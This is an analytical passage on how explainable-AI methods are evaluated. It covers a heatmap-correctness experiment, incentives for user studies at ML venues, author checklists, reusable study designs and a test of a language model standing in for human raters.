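Testing without users would be easier to defend if better scores reliably led to better understanding. Baer and colleagues ran an experiment to check this. They showed participants line charts, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs. A simulated AI classified each chart as containing a peak or a valley, and a heatmap showed where to look. Each participant saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness, from complete overlap with the peak or valley down to 55%.

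After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more charts without feedback. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

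Participants with 70% or 55% correct heatmaps predicted the AI's answers significantly worse than those with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% correctness was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference.

Baer and colleagues interpret this as a possible threshold below which further errors no longer matter. A simpler interpretation is that performance declines steadily until it reaches chance, which would produce much the same results. At 70% correctness, participants were already only about four points above guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

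Either way, the experiment gives some support to screening methods for correctness first, because people learned little from the poor heatmaps. But screening isn't enough, because even with fully correct heatmaps, 28 of the 51 participants got fewer than 16 of the 20 charts right. Participants' ratings were also unreliable. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole did barely better than guessing.

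Baer and colleagues could set the explanations' correctness exactly because they invented both the data and the AI's rule, but researchers working with a real model have to estimate correctness with metrics such as deletion, which may behave differently. The participants also had no job to do, so the study measured their understanding rather than their performance at work.

### How to test the incentive argument

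Researchers could test the incentive argument by comparing acceptance rates for similar papers with and without user studies. If user studies bring little reward, the rates should be about the same. If papers with user studies are accepted much more often, authors already have a good reason to run them, and the argument is weaker.

ICLR would be a good place to start comparing acceptance rates for XAI papers with and without user studies, because it publishes reviews and scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. With 1,000 XAI submissions, 100 of which had a user study, and an overall acceptance rate of 30%, a team could reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points. Detecting a smaller gap would require several years of papers. The team could also count how often reviewers ask for a user study or criticise an applied paper for lacking novelty.

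Such a comparison could still mislead, because teams that have the resources for user studies may write better papers in other respects. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment in which each reviewer scores one of two versions of the same paper, one with a user study and the other with extra benchmark results that took similar effort.

Moshkovitz and colleagues note that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction venues, which they did not survey. That fits the incentive argument, but researchers in that field also have different training and study different questions. A fairer comparison would follow people who publish in both fields. If they include user studies in their CHI papers but not in their NeurIPS papers, a lack of skill or access is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of topic still could, so the comparison should pair papers on similar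 methods.

### Which remedies address which cause

Two papers, one by Moshkovitz and colleagues and one by Orgad and colleagues, end with checklists for authors. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for a clear definition, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. Orgad and colleagues ask authors to name their audience and the decisions their findings should support, and to test the proposed action where possible. Checklists may help change habits, since some authors probably never consider these questions, but they are voluntary and don't make trials any cheaper. Srinivas, a co-author of the Moshkovitz checklist, admits that the team's own papers don't necessarily meet it.

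Reviewers could give such lists more force. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to recognise the design of an evaluation as a contribution, which would directly reward researchers for that work. Reviewers should ask for evidence that matches a paper's claims, and accept a narrower claim where a trial is impossible. Requiring a user study from every paper would be a mistake, because authors could comply with a token study, such as asking three colleagues whether they like a heatmap.

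**Reusable experiment designs.** The 20 participants in the Dagstuhl seminar sketched three studies that other teams could adapt:

- Medical experts correct a model's labels for tumour images, with or without explanations, and the researchers retrain the model on the corrections.
- Applicants, hiring managers and others judge whether a hiring system seems fair.
- Nurses choose which patient gets a free intensive care bed, first alone and then with an AI ranking, which comes with an explanation for some of them.

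The nursing study is the most useful template because it has a realistic decision, a group that sees the ranking alone, and separate results for cases where the AI is wrong. The hiring study relies mainly on questionnaires, so it would measure impressions of fairness. In the tumour study, the model gets only three of the suggested 20 images wrong, so thirty experts would make 90 decisions about its mistakes, split between the groups.

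Stumpf and colleagues report no results from these designs. A ready-made plan saves time, but researchers still have to recruit participants such as nurses. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that online workers could play job applicants, but acknowledge that specialists such as hiring managers are harder to imitate.

Using language models in place of users would remove the recruitment problem. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. They compared its average ratings of four explanations on all eight qualities with those of 48 people, which gave 32 pairs. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked all 32 in the same order.

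The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the model generally rated explanations much higher for clarity than for helping users act. If people do the same, the correlation can be high even if the model is bad at identifying the better explanation. The model ranked the four explanations in nearly the opposite order from people on helping users act (−0.89), though four explanations are too few to prove much. Its faithfulness ratings were also almost unrelated to the results of a test that removes the most important features first.

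Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues say their system should complement human evaluation, and suggest using it to screen large numbers of explanations. A newer model might match people's ratings more closely, but it would still be predicting opinions. The fraud analysts had favourable opinions of the explanations, yet their decisions got slower and no better. A survey should therefore code a test that uses such a model as a simulated user study. Replacing lay raters also saves little money, since the 48 people cost £312.

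Moshkovitz and colleagues propose testing whether an automated score predicts how well people do a particular job, then using the score to evaluate later methods. One expensive trial could then support many automated evaluations. But some explanations have to work better than others in the trial. In the fraud study, random features led to about the same regret as the real explanations, so there was no benefit for a metric to predict.
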